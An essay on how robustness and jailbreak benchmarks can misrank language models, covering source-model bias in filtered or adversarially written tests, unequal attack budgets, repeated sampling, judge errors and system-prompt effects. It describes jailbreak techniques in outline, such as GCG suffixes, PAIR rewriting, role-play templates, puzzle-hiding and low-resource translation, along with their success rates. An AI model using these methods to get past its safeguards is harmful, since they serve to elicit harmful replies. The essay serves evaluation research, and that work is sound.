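Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 candidate questions and get 200 wrong, so both score 80%. Their failures have 80 questions in common. A tester who wants a harder test keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong. A now scores 0%, while B fails on the 80 shared questions, answers the other 120 correctly and scores 60%. If the tester keeps B's failures instead, B scores 0% and A scores 60%. Both models answer the same questions in each test, but the model whose failures were used to build the test looks less robust.

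The size of this distortion depends on how many failures the models share. If A and B failed on the same 200 questions, both would score 0% on either test. If their failures were unrelated, they would share about 40, and B would score 80% on A's failures, just as it did on the full set.

Evidence on how much current models' failures overlap is mixed. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' answers with people's in published experiments, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to do well or badly on the same experiments. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a visual test of 85 questions, the questions that six recent models got right overlapped only weakly, but the models got so few right that most of their failures must have overlapped. GPT-5.5 answered nine questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered three, so they failed together on at least 73. Keeping only the questions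 that one model failed can't change scores much on such a test, but it could reverse the two models' ranking. On GPT-5.5's failures, GPT-5.5 would score 0% and Fable 5 up to 4%.

### Filtering a test with one model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of the source model on a large scale. They used AFLite, a 2020 algorithm that makes a dataset harder by removing its easy questions. The original version filtered a whole dataset before anyone split it into training and test questions. Phang and colleagues adapted it so that the test questions never influenced the filter:

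1. They fine-tuned the source model on a small part of the training data and used it to turn every question into a list of numbers.
2. They trained 64 weak classifiers on these lists, each on a different random sample of the training questions.
3. Every classifier answered every test question. AFLite removed a question if at least 75% of the classifiers, 48 of the 64, got it right.
4. AFLite also removed the easiest training questions, then went back to step 2 with the rest. It stopped when a round found too few easy training questions.

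In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test questions. The remaining questions are hard to answer from the source model's representations of text, though they aren't exactly that model's failures, since the weak classifiers did the answering.

Phang and colleagues used 18 pretrained models, ranging from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, both as source models and as models under test. They included several sizes of BERT and of its successors RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. In two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers fine-tuned the models under test separately from the source models, so a source model and a model under test were different copies even when they shared a pretrained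 base.

Filtering with a stronger source model generally lowered scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the largest version of DeBERTa v3, the strongest of the 18 models. On three of the datasets, however, the weakest models did slightly better as the source model got stronger, perhaps because filtering with a weak source model keeps the questions that other weak models also get wrong.

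A model under test usually fell several places in the ranking when it shared a pretrained base with the source model. The weakest models were already at or near the bottom, and no model rose. A model trained separately on the same base therefore had much of the source model's disadvantage.

The ranking also varied with the source model when the researchers ignored these related pairs. On MNLI and SNLI, strong source models disrupted the ranking. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the better models still tended to rank higher, though their order was not consistent.

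Phang and colleagues suggest two explanations for this instability. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or a strong filter may leave questions on which every model is close to guessing, so that chance decides much of the order. With the strongest filters on MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, where guessing would give 33%. Neighbouring models in the ranking were therefore about 0.6 percentage points apart on average. If 1,000 questions remained, the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points, which is large enough to swap neighbours.

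The second reading also helps explain why Cosmos QA was more stable. Before any filtering, the seven models with the highest average scores spanned 13 points on Cosmos QA but only 1.7 on MNLI, so their order on MNLI could easily change. But noise does not explain the penalty on related models well. It would pull down models near the top, which have little room to rise, but it should also lift some of those further down.

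Most models did poorly at launch on the expert-level questions in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), and the company warned that small differences in accuracy did not show which model was better. To account for such noise, its leaderboard ranks each model by how many others are significantly better, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. This keeps readers from taking chance differences seriously, but it can't remove bias in the choice of questions.

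### Disputed and faulty questions

Filtering for difficulty also raises the share of questions on which people disagree. For MNLI and SNLI, five people labelled each test question, and the datasets include only questions on which at least three agreed. The table shows the average agreement.

| Questions | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Left after filtering with the weakest model | 87.2% | 85.8% |
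| Left after filtering with BERT-Large | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Left after filtering with RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Left after filtering with the strongest model | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Removed by the strongest model in the first round | 90.6% | 89.6% |

With five labels per question, one dissenter means 80% agreement, so the questions left by the strongest filter averaged more than one dissenter each. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for such questions and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. Ordinary scoring gives a model no credit for a reasonable minority answer.

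Wrong answer keys cause a similar problem, because they count correct answers as failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model is marked wrong on those 20 and on 100 others. The faulty questions are 2% of the full set but 17% of the model's recorded failures.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers had picked questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ elsewhere in the exam. Selecting questions that models fail probably isn't the only cause of these errors, since expert questions are also hard to check.

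### Questions written or altered to defeat a model

A tester can also pay people to write new questions that a model gets wrong, rather than filter existing ones. The writers see the model's answer to each attempt and can try again, which amounts to a manual black-box attack.

ANLI, a 2020 dataset in the same format as MNLI, came from three rounds of such writing. Its developers used BERT-Large as the source model in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, retraining the model each time on the questions from earlier rounds. When Phang and colleagues tested their own models on ANLI, about half scored no better than chance on the first round, while the stronger ones did clearly better. On the later rounds, only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance.

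RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds written against it. A model that simply lacked the ability to answer would score about 33%, so a much lower score means the questions led it to wrong answers. The copy that Phang and colleagues tested had never trained on ANLI, unlike the one the writers had faced. Many of the weaknesses the writers found were therefore evidently common to RoBERTa-Large in general and not just to one trained copy.

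AdversarialQA, also from 2020, consists of questions whose answers are taken from a passage. Its three sets of questions were written against BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and an older network called BiDAF. Questions written against stronger models were again harder for nearly every model, with some sign that they were harder still for the source model. Phang and colleagues treat this as weak evidence, because they tested only two of the source models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. The source models were also weaker than the ones that had disrupted the rankings most in the AFLite experiments.

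AdvGLUE (2021) created most of its questions by running attack algorithms such as TextFooler on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and people then checked the altered sentences. This puts BERT and RoBERTa at the same kind of disadvantage as A on a test made of A's failures. The disadvantage may be larger than with AFLite, because an attack keeps adjusting a sentence until that particular classifier gets it wrong. A BERT model's low score on AdvGLUE is therefore weaker evidence of poor robustness than the same score from an unrelated model.

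### Selecting with several models

Using more than one source model spreads the disadvantage among them. The opening example can include a third model, C, which also fails on 200 of the 1,000 questions. C shares 80 failures with A and 80 with B, and both sets of 80 include the 32 questions on which all three models fail.

| Questions in the test | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
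| A's failures | 200 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Failures of A or B | 320 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Failures of both A and B | 80 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

When A and B are both source models, the test correctly ranks them equally, but C, which was not used to select the inputs, now looks better than either. The disadvantage to A and B is largest when inputs are kept only if both models fail on them.

Humanity's Last Exam used the strict rule, in which the organisers tested each question on leading models and removed it if any answered correctly (Texas A&M, 2026). In early results, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. Newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have since reached 40% to 50%. Models improved a great deal over that time, but the scores exaggerate the improvement if the organisers used the early models to choose the questions.

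*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that used a much looser rule. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In May and June 2026, the researchers ran each candidate question four times on five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. They kept a question if any model got it wrong at least once. After further checks, 321 candidate questions remained.

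Such a rule lets in many questions that the source models nearly always answer correctly. If all five models have a 2% chance of error on a question, the chance of at least one error in the 20 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Each model would still answer that question correctly 98% of the time in a new test. The source models' disadvantage should therefore be far smaller than A's in the opening example.

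The finished benchmark has 136 families of prompts, each with a selected question and three variations on it. This probably weakens the selection effect further, since the variations won't necessarily make the same model fail. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that at least three of four people had answered each selected question correctly, which should keep out most disputed or faulty questions.

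In November, Kelly and colleagues ranked 18 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% of families, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. All three are newer than the five models used for selection. If any of those five are ranked beside them, the older models' scores reflect both their lower reliability and the penalty for having been used for selection.

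The newer models may also have inherited some of their predecessors' weaknesses. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the selection panel and OpenAI had one, so more of the questions may reflect Google's and Anthropic's failures. That could have helped Astra, though Astra may simply be more reliable. Comparing Astra with Fable 5.2 only on questions that a Google model got wrong and the other panel models got right would remove much of this doubt.

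### Leaving out source models and renewing the test

Phang and colleagues recommend against using source models to measure how difficult an adversarial test is. Removing them from the ranking as well eliminates the most obvious unfairness, but models related to them can still be at a disadvantage. Suppose model D has the same pretrained base as A and also fails 200 of the 1,000 questions, 160 of which A fails too. On a test made of A's failures, D scores 20% and C scores 60%, although both scored 80% on the full set.

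Excluding relatives of the source models as well can leave few models to rank. Source models are often among the best available, because stronger models produce harder tests, and their successors are the models people most want to compare. On Humanity's First Exam, at least 12 of the 18 ranked models come from the three developers whose models helped choose the questions.

Regularly renewing the questions keeps a test difficult and makes training on old questions less useful to developers. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. But the source models change with each renewal. If contributors mostly try their questions on Astra, the next version will contain more of Astra's failures, and Astra could lose its lead without becoming less reliable. Scores from the old and new versions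 would also not be comparable.

Testers can keep more information by recording which model failed each question and giving a separate score for each source model. Phang and colleagues suggest something similar for AFLite, weighting the subsets chosen by different source models. They expect this to make rankings steadier, but to require much more computation and leave the problem of disputed labels unsolved.

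With separate scores, a reader could compare A and B on C's failures alone. Both would score 60%, which correctly shows them as equal, but only because C shares as many failures with A as with B. On D's failures, A would score 20% and B would probably score much higher.

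## What goes wrong when each model is attacked separately

Testers can avoid building a test from one model's failures by running a new attack on every model. But the same attack may search some models more thoroughly than others. If the judge makes no mistakes,

attack success rate = true failure rate × share of failures found

The true failure rate is 1 minus robust accuracy. The share found is the fraction of items with a failing input on which the attack succeeds. In this made-up example, the attack puts two models in the wrong order:

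| Model | True failure rate | Share found | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 45% |

A fails on more items than B but looks more robust, because testers see only the last column. A's true failure rate is only 1.2 times B's, so the order is wrong whenever the share of failures the attack finds on B is more than 1.2 times the share it finds on A. Gradient masking can push the share found close to zero, but much smaller differences between models are enough to reverse a ranking.

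### Steps, queries and arithmetic operations

Testers often allow the same number of steps or queries in every test to make the comparison fair, but what counts as a step differs between attacks. Beyer and colleagues measured the computation in one step of five attacks, using the computation needed to sample one more 256-token reply as the unit. The last column converts their figures into equal budgets.

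| Attack | Cost of one step, in replies | Steps for the price of 100 GCG steps |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 | 263 |
| BEAST, a beam search for suffixes | 45 | 204 |
| GCG | 92 | 100 |
| AutoDAN, a genetic search that starts from handwritten prompts | 322 | 29 |
| REINFORCE-GCG, which also has a judge score sampled replies | 392 | 23 |

A test that allows 100 steps of each attack therefore gives REINFORCE-GCG about 11 times as much computation as PAIR.

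Papers also count queries differently. Two papers report success after ten queries on 200 HarmBench requests, for the same two open models from Alibaba. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts a whole GCG step as one query, although each step tries 128 candidate suffixes. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts every call to the model under test, apparently including the candidates.

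| Attack and model | Ehghaghi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on Qwen2.5-3B | 81% | 0.5% |
| GCG on Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 0% |
| PAIR on Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 50.5% |
| PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 41.5% |

The counting method probably explains most of the difference for GCG, but it can't explain the difference for PAIR, which sends one prompt at a time. For PAIR, the two teams used different attacker models and judges.

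Ehghaghi and colleagues propose counting arithmetic operations instead. Running a model forward over some text takes about

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations. They charge each GCG step for 128 forward passes to test the candidates, plus the equivalent of three more for the gradient. With 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens, that comes to 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or about 183 trillion operations. Writing a 250-token reply takes about 3.5 trillion. PAIR's cost includes running the attacker model, and every attack also pays for the judge.

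They then plot a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of requests defeated against the average number of operations per request as the step limit rises to ten. Each attack stops at its first success. If every attack on one model succeeds at the first step and every attack on another succeeds at the tenth, the attack success rate is 100% for both, but the second model takes about ten times as much computation to defeat. The researchers summarise each curve by the computation needed to defeat half of the requests.

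This measure has its own bias when models differ in size. GCG needed 20 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 400 trillion with the 7-billion version, a 20-fold increase. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. The harder search accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.3. Success after ten steps also fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was somewhat harder to attack, but much less than 20 times harder.

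Beyer and colleagues compare models by dividing the number of operations an attack uses by the model's number of parameters, so that a small model doesn't look weak merely because it takes less compute to run. This works better for measuring how hard a model is to search, but estimating the compute a real attacker would need requires the undivided count.

The absolute figures in *Risk Under Pressure* also need some caution. At the input length the paper gives for the judge, one verdict would take about 30 trillion operations, more than the total it reports for several successful attacks.

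### Safety training that reverses the ranking

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version its developers had trained further for safety. They attacked both models with GCG, PAIR and a set of handwritten templates, such as role-play instructions. The requests came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests that partly overlaps with HarmBench. The table gives success rates after ten steps.

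| Attack | HarmBench: Qwen3-4B | HarmBench: SafeRL | JailbreakBench: Qwen3-4B | JailbreakBench: SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | 28% | 63% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 96% | 74% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

A tester who used only GCG would conclude that the safety training had made the model much worse, while one who used only PAIR would conclude that it had helped a lot. Both gaps are far larger than the variation between the ten runs of each test. The small gap under templates on HarmBench disappears on JailbreakBench.

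The ranking under PAIR also depends on how much computation the attack uses. SafeRL failed more often than the original model when the attack used little computation, and did better than the original only when the attack ran longer.

The researchers suggest that SafeRL does badly against GCG because its safety training used attacks written in ordinary language, while GCG produces strange strings. That is plausible, but the GCG search was also very short. It started from 20 exclamation marks and changed at most one token per step, so at least ten exclamation marks remained at the end. Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps.

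If the allowed set includes every change that any of the three attacks can make, and the judge's verdicts are right, then Qwen3-4B's true failure rate on HarmBench is at least 98%, the rate at which PAIR succeeded, and SafeRL's is at least 83%. SafeRL can therefore be at most two points worse than Qwen3-4B, although its measured failure rate under GCG is 31 points higher. By the two-factor formula, GCG found about 37% of the failures on Qwen3-4B and between 67% and 81% of those on SafeRL. If the allowed set includes only suffixes, however, PAIR's successes don't count and the true rates are unknown, so SafeRL could really be the weaker model.

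Even a change to GCG's goal can change which model looks more robust. Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 replies per request. With GCG's usual goal of an agreeable opening, its success rate was 87% against Gemma 3 1B and 79% against Llama 3.1 8B. When the goal was instead to make the first word of the reply as unpredictable as possible, the order reversed, with 79% for Gemma and 84% for Llama. The gaps of five to eight points on 100 requests could be partly chance, but both tests used the same algorithm, judge, and number of steps and samples.

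The same paper by Ehghaghi and colleagues includes a transfer attack, in which suffixes found on another model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests against Qwen3-8B. The paper identifies that other model as Tulu3-8B-DPO in the set-up but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results. The low compute reported for the attack fits Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smaller model, better. The paper includes no direct attack on Qwen3-8B for comparison, so the 15% is weak evidence about how robust Qwen3-8B is.

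### Thirty attacks on ten models

*Risk Under Pressure* covers three attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn published descriptions of 30 attacks into working code, then ran all of them on ten models with the same requests and judge. None of the 30 uses gradients.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 failed on an average of 29.5% of requests, but the rate for individual attacks ranged from 0% (for six of them) to 94%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, had a much lower average of 9.1%, and 15 of the attacks never succeeded against it. However, Mousetrap, which hides the request in a puzzle and gives the model steps for decoding it, succeeded 82% of the time.

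An average over attacks is therefore a poor estimate of the true failure rate. One failing input is enough to show that a model fails on a request, so the most successful attack gives a better lower bound than the average. Measured this way, GPT-5.1 fails on at least 94% of the requests and GPT-OSS-120B on at least 82%. The average makes GPT-OSS-120B look three times as safe as GPT-5.1, but these lower bounds don't establish which model is more robust.

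The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Fang and colleagues grouped attacks by how they search:

| Type of attack | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries several versions and keeps the best | 45.0% | 50.9% |
| Revises the prompt using the model's replies | 71.5% | 26.8% |

GPT-4 looks slightly safer than GPT-5.1 in the first row and far less safe in the second. Most of GPT-5.1's 50.9% comes from two variants of a single attack, JAIL-CON, which succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. The other three attacks in that group averaged about 24%, so including both JAIL-CON variants roughly doubles GPT-5.1's score for the group.

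Attack developers also tend to design for the models available to them. Of the 30 published attack results that Fang and colleagues set out to reproduce, 28 were for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. This may partly explain GPT-4o's high average of 74.5%, and attacks designed on GPT-5.1 might expose more of its failures.

An attack's measured success also depends on how well it is implemented. The agents' versions matched the published success rates to within 0.3 percentage points on average, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 above. For five attacks, letting the agents read the original code as well as the paper raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. Each attack also kept the budget from its original paper, so the 30 results don't represent equal effort.

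### Counting one reply or the best of many

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the test measures it accurately. Their main example is a 2023 comparison on Llama-2-13B-Chat, in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for a new method that only changes the settings for sampling replies and 31% for GCG.

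The new method sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a separate scoring model picked the worst one for the judge. GCG's test used one reply per request. As with Best-of-N, more attempts raise the chance of getting at least one harmful reply. A model with a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply on each independent attempt would score about 1% with one reply and about 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²) with 392. The figures of 89% and 31% can't show which attack is better because they are based on different numbers of attempts.

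If every model gives the same number of replies per request, their scores measure the same thing, but the ranking can still depend on that number, as Beyer and colleagues found with Gemma and Llama. Suppose one model always gives a harmful reply to 20 of 100 requests and never to the other 80, while a second has a 20% chance of giving a harmful reply each time it answers any request. With one reply per request, both score 20% on average. With 49, the first still gives a harmful reply to only 20% of requests, while the second gives at least one to almost all of them.

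Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, more requests had at least a small chance of getting a harmful reply, so the success rate over 49 replies increased.

Repeatedly sampling replies to unaltered requests can rival elaborate attacks. The researchers sent 160 such requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one reply that their judge counted as harmful. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on that model with the same requests and about 50 attempts each. The best attack reached 88% and most stayed below 60%, although that study used a different judge.

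Some of those requests were not harmful, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that OpenAI's rules clearly prohibited the model from answering only one of the ten requests about politics. A model that answers the others may be behaving correctly, and a model that refuses everything gets a better robustness score than it deserves.

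### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

Mistakes by the judge add a further step to the two-factor formula. Let s be the share of items on which the attack really succeeds. With one reply per item, the expected measured rate is

s × (share of real successes the judge recognises) + (1 − s) × (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's replies. The counts below, for 100 replies per system, follow from their figures.

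| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful replies the judge recognises | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless replies the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more harmful replies from A and wrongly flags more harmless ones from B, which creates a 14-point difference between equal systems. In a similar real case, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two of their judges often labeled a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

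Repeated sampling makes such mistakes more damaging. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, then 392 harmless replies have a 98% chance of producing at least one false success.

A judge can also label a reply unsafe after the attack has drifted from the original request. In one of the successful PAIR attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues published, the original request was for a way to download torrents from The Pirate Bay without getting caught. By the tenth prompt, the request had become how to set up a torrent client to share open-source software. The model gave ordinary advice, and the judge, which was given only the latest prompt and the reply, labeled it unsafe. If many of Qwen3-4B's failures under PAIR are like this, its true failure rate is lower than 98%, and there is less evidence that GCG misranked it against SafeRL.

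*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges using eight attacks, three models and 50 requests. The first, a keyword judge, counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. The second is a small classifier trained on human preferences between replies. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, checks whether the reply refuses and whether it is specific and convincing.

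The judges' results differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by keywords, the highest of the eight attacks, and 2.7% when judged by Qwen3-30B, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

The models' average scores kept the same order under all three judges, but their scores under PAIR did not:

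| Judge | All attacks: Llama 2 | All attacks: Qwen3 | All attacks: Vicuna | PAIR: Llama 2 | PAIR: Qwen3 | PAIR: Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% | 88% | 90% | 96% |
| Classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 60% | 34% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 8% | 20% | 34% |

Under PAIR, Llama 2 ranks as the least robust of the three models when the classifier is the judge and the most robust when Qwen3-30B is. A test with one attack and one judge could therefore support either conclusion.

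Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each unaltered request 100 times at an ordinary temperature. In the main test, which used one reply per request, no request had succeeded under any judge. With 100 replies, the success rate was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. An informal reading of the replies gave a rate of about 42%, so most of the increase under the keyword judge was probably false, but the model did give some harmful answers that a single attempt had missed.

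The ranking of two attacks on Vicuna reversed when both had the same limit on replies per request. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, initially succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not fully explain the reversal.

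### The same attack under another system prompt

Companies usually place a system prompt, or standing instructions, before a user's conversation, but most tests leave it out or use a default. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found attack prompts with no special system prompt in place, then reused them after telling the model to adopt one of five personalities, none of which concerned safety.

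The table shows success rates on 50 requests for two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, using the random-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

| System prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2% | 14% |
| Open | 14% | 38% |
| Conscientious | 58% | 14% |
| Extraverted | 16% | 18% |
| Agreeable | 10% | 6% |
| Neurotic | 44% | 22% |

The larger model fails more often in three rows and the smaller one in the other three. Two of the gaps are only one or two requests, but the reversal between the default and conscientious prompts is too large to dismiss as chance. Attack success also fell in some cases, such as AutoDAN's against Llama-3.1-8B, which dropped from 54% with the default prompt to 2% with one of the personalities.

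One wording of a personality prompt is still a small sample. Llama-2-13B failed on 6% of requests with the original agreeable prompt, but on an average of 18.4% with ten paraphrases of it. Park and colleagues also did not search again under each system prompt, so they did not fully attack the altered set-ups directly. Doing so might narrow the differences between the set-ups or find many more failures.

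### Rankings that stay the same

Some rankings stay the same when the attack changes. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu3-8B, an open chat model, at four stages of its training. The version trained to imitate good replies was the most robust under GCG, PAIR and template attacks. The next stage trained the model on preferences between replies, and the last on tasks with checkable answers. These two later versions ranked next, in the same order under each attack, although they were nearly tied under GCG. The original model, with no chat training, failed on every request under all three attacks.

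TriageFuzz, an attack by Chen and colleagues, uses a helper model to estimate which words in a request are most likely to cause a refusal, and an attacker model rewrites those parts. The helper then picks the most promising versions for further rewriting. In the main tests the helper was Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing it with Qwen2-7B or Mistral-7B typically changed success rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points and left the six models under test in the same order.

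The likely reason is that models largely refuse the same requests. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations in a middle layer of each model to score how strongly that model leaned towards refusing a prompt. For most pairs of models, the rankings of prompts by this score had a correlation close to 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. The helper also only guides the rewriting, and every new prompt still goes to the model under test, so the attack depends less on the helper than a transfer attack does on its source model.

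The table compares TriageFuzz with PAIR and with TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several lines of rewriting and drops the weak ones.

| Model under test | TriageFuzz, 10 queries | TriageFuzz, 25 queries | PAIR, 25 queries | TAP, 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5% | 88.0% | 29.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.5% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 46.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.0% | 93.5% | 58.0% | 56.0% |
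| Gemma-7B | 70.5% | 96.0% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.0% | 94.5% | 67.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.0% | 93.0% | 79.5% | 81.5% |

The Llama models are generally harder to defeat than the Qwen models under all three attacks. But all three use a language model to rewrite the request, so they may miss the same weaknesses, and GCG or a puzzle-based attack could produce a different order.

The query budget also affects how the models rank, even with the same attack. TriageFuzz succeeds most often on Qwen2.5-3B with ten queries, but on Gemma-7B with 25. At 25 queries, four of the six models are within three points of each other, so small changes in the attack could easily reorder them.

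## Tests generated without consulting the model

Another way to test robustness is to alter inputs at random, using rules fixed in advance. The tester doesn't use any model's gradients or answers, so every model can be tested on the same altered inputs. This also avoids the bias of a test built from one model's failures, which favours some models over others.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, built a test of this kind for models that write code. They altered the prompts of the Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP and ran the usual unit tests on the programs the models wrote. The abstract counts over 30 transformations, while the text describes 28:

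| Part of the prompt | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring, which says what the function should do | 10 | Typos, synonyms, translation into German and back |
| Function name | 6 | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` or `finf_char_long` |
| Code syntax | 6 | Dead code, a `while` loop for a `for` loop, a renamed variable |
| Code format | 6 | Blank lines, tabs for spaces, comments for a docstring |

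For the syntax and format changes, the prompt also included the first half of a correct solution, which the model had to finish. When a rule made random changes, the researchers generated five versions of each prompt.

They left out attacks that need feedback from a model because such attacks often take more computation and it is hard to keep their changes natural. They wanted changes that programmers might plausibly make. In one example, the original docstring asks whether "all the numbers are different from each other are not". Translation into German and back corrected the grammar, but InCoder-6B, which had solved the original, then wrote `!=` instead of `==`.

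Five people who knew Python compared 150 altered prompts with the originals. They gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a slight change and 0 for a completely different meaning. The average was 0.92, and most of the five gave a 1 for 90% of the prompts. Some of the remaining prompts may not be fair tests. In one docstring, the synonym rule changed "a string" to "a chain", which is not a term in Python.

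### Scoring the altered prompts

Suppose a model writes correct programs for four of a problem's five altered prompts. An average would give it 80% for that problem, but ReCode counts the problem as a failure. Wang and colleagues define three measures, which take this form when the model writes one program per prompt:

Robust Pass = problems solved in all s altered versions / all problems

Robust Drop = (pass@1 on the original prompts − Robust Pass) / pass@1 on the original prompts

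Robust Relative = (problems lost + problems gained) / all problems

A problem is lost if the model solves the original version but fails at least one altered version, and gained if it fails the original but solves at least one altered version. For example, a model might solve 50 of 100 original problems, all five altered versions of 30 of those 50, and some but not all altered versions of ten problems it had failed. Its Robust Pass is then 30%, its Robust Drop is 40% and its Robust Relative is (20 + 10)/100, or 30%.

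If the model writes n programs for each prompt, Robust Pass generalises to the average over problems of

1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and r is the number of sampling rounds in which the programs for all s versions pass. The result estimates the chance that at least one of k rounds succeeds on every version.

Robust Relative can reveal changes that cancel out in an average. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports that renaming identifiers in hardware designs raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 percentage points, even though the model then failed 19.5% of the cases it had previously answered correctly.

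### Results for the models of 2022

The table shows pass@1 on the original HumanEval prompts, followed by Robust Pass, which counts a problem only if the model solves every version under every transformation in the group. The docstring group has 38 altered prompts per problem, because seven of its ten transformations have five random versions each and the other three have one. The CodeGen models are the single-language variants.

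| Changes to | CodeGen 16B | CodeGen 6B | InCoder 6B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% → 12.8% | 26.2% → 10.4% | 15.2% → 6.7% | 12.2% → 3.7% |
| Function name | 30.5% → 21.3% | 26.2% → 14.6% | 15.2% → 9.8% | 12.2% → 7.3% |
| Syntax | 54.9% → 15.9% | 51.8% → 15.2% | 32.3% → 7.9% | 25.0% → 7.9% |
| Format | 54.9% → 35.4% | 51.8% → 27.4% | 32.3% → 17.1% | 25.0% → 10.4% |

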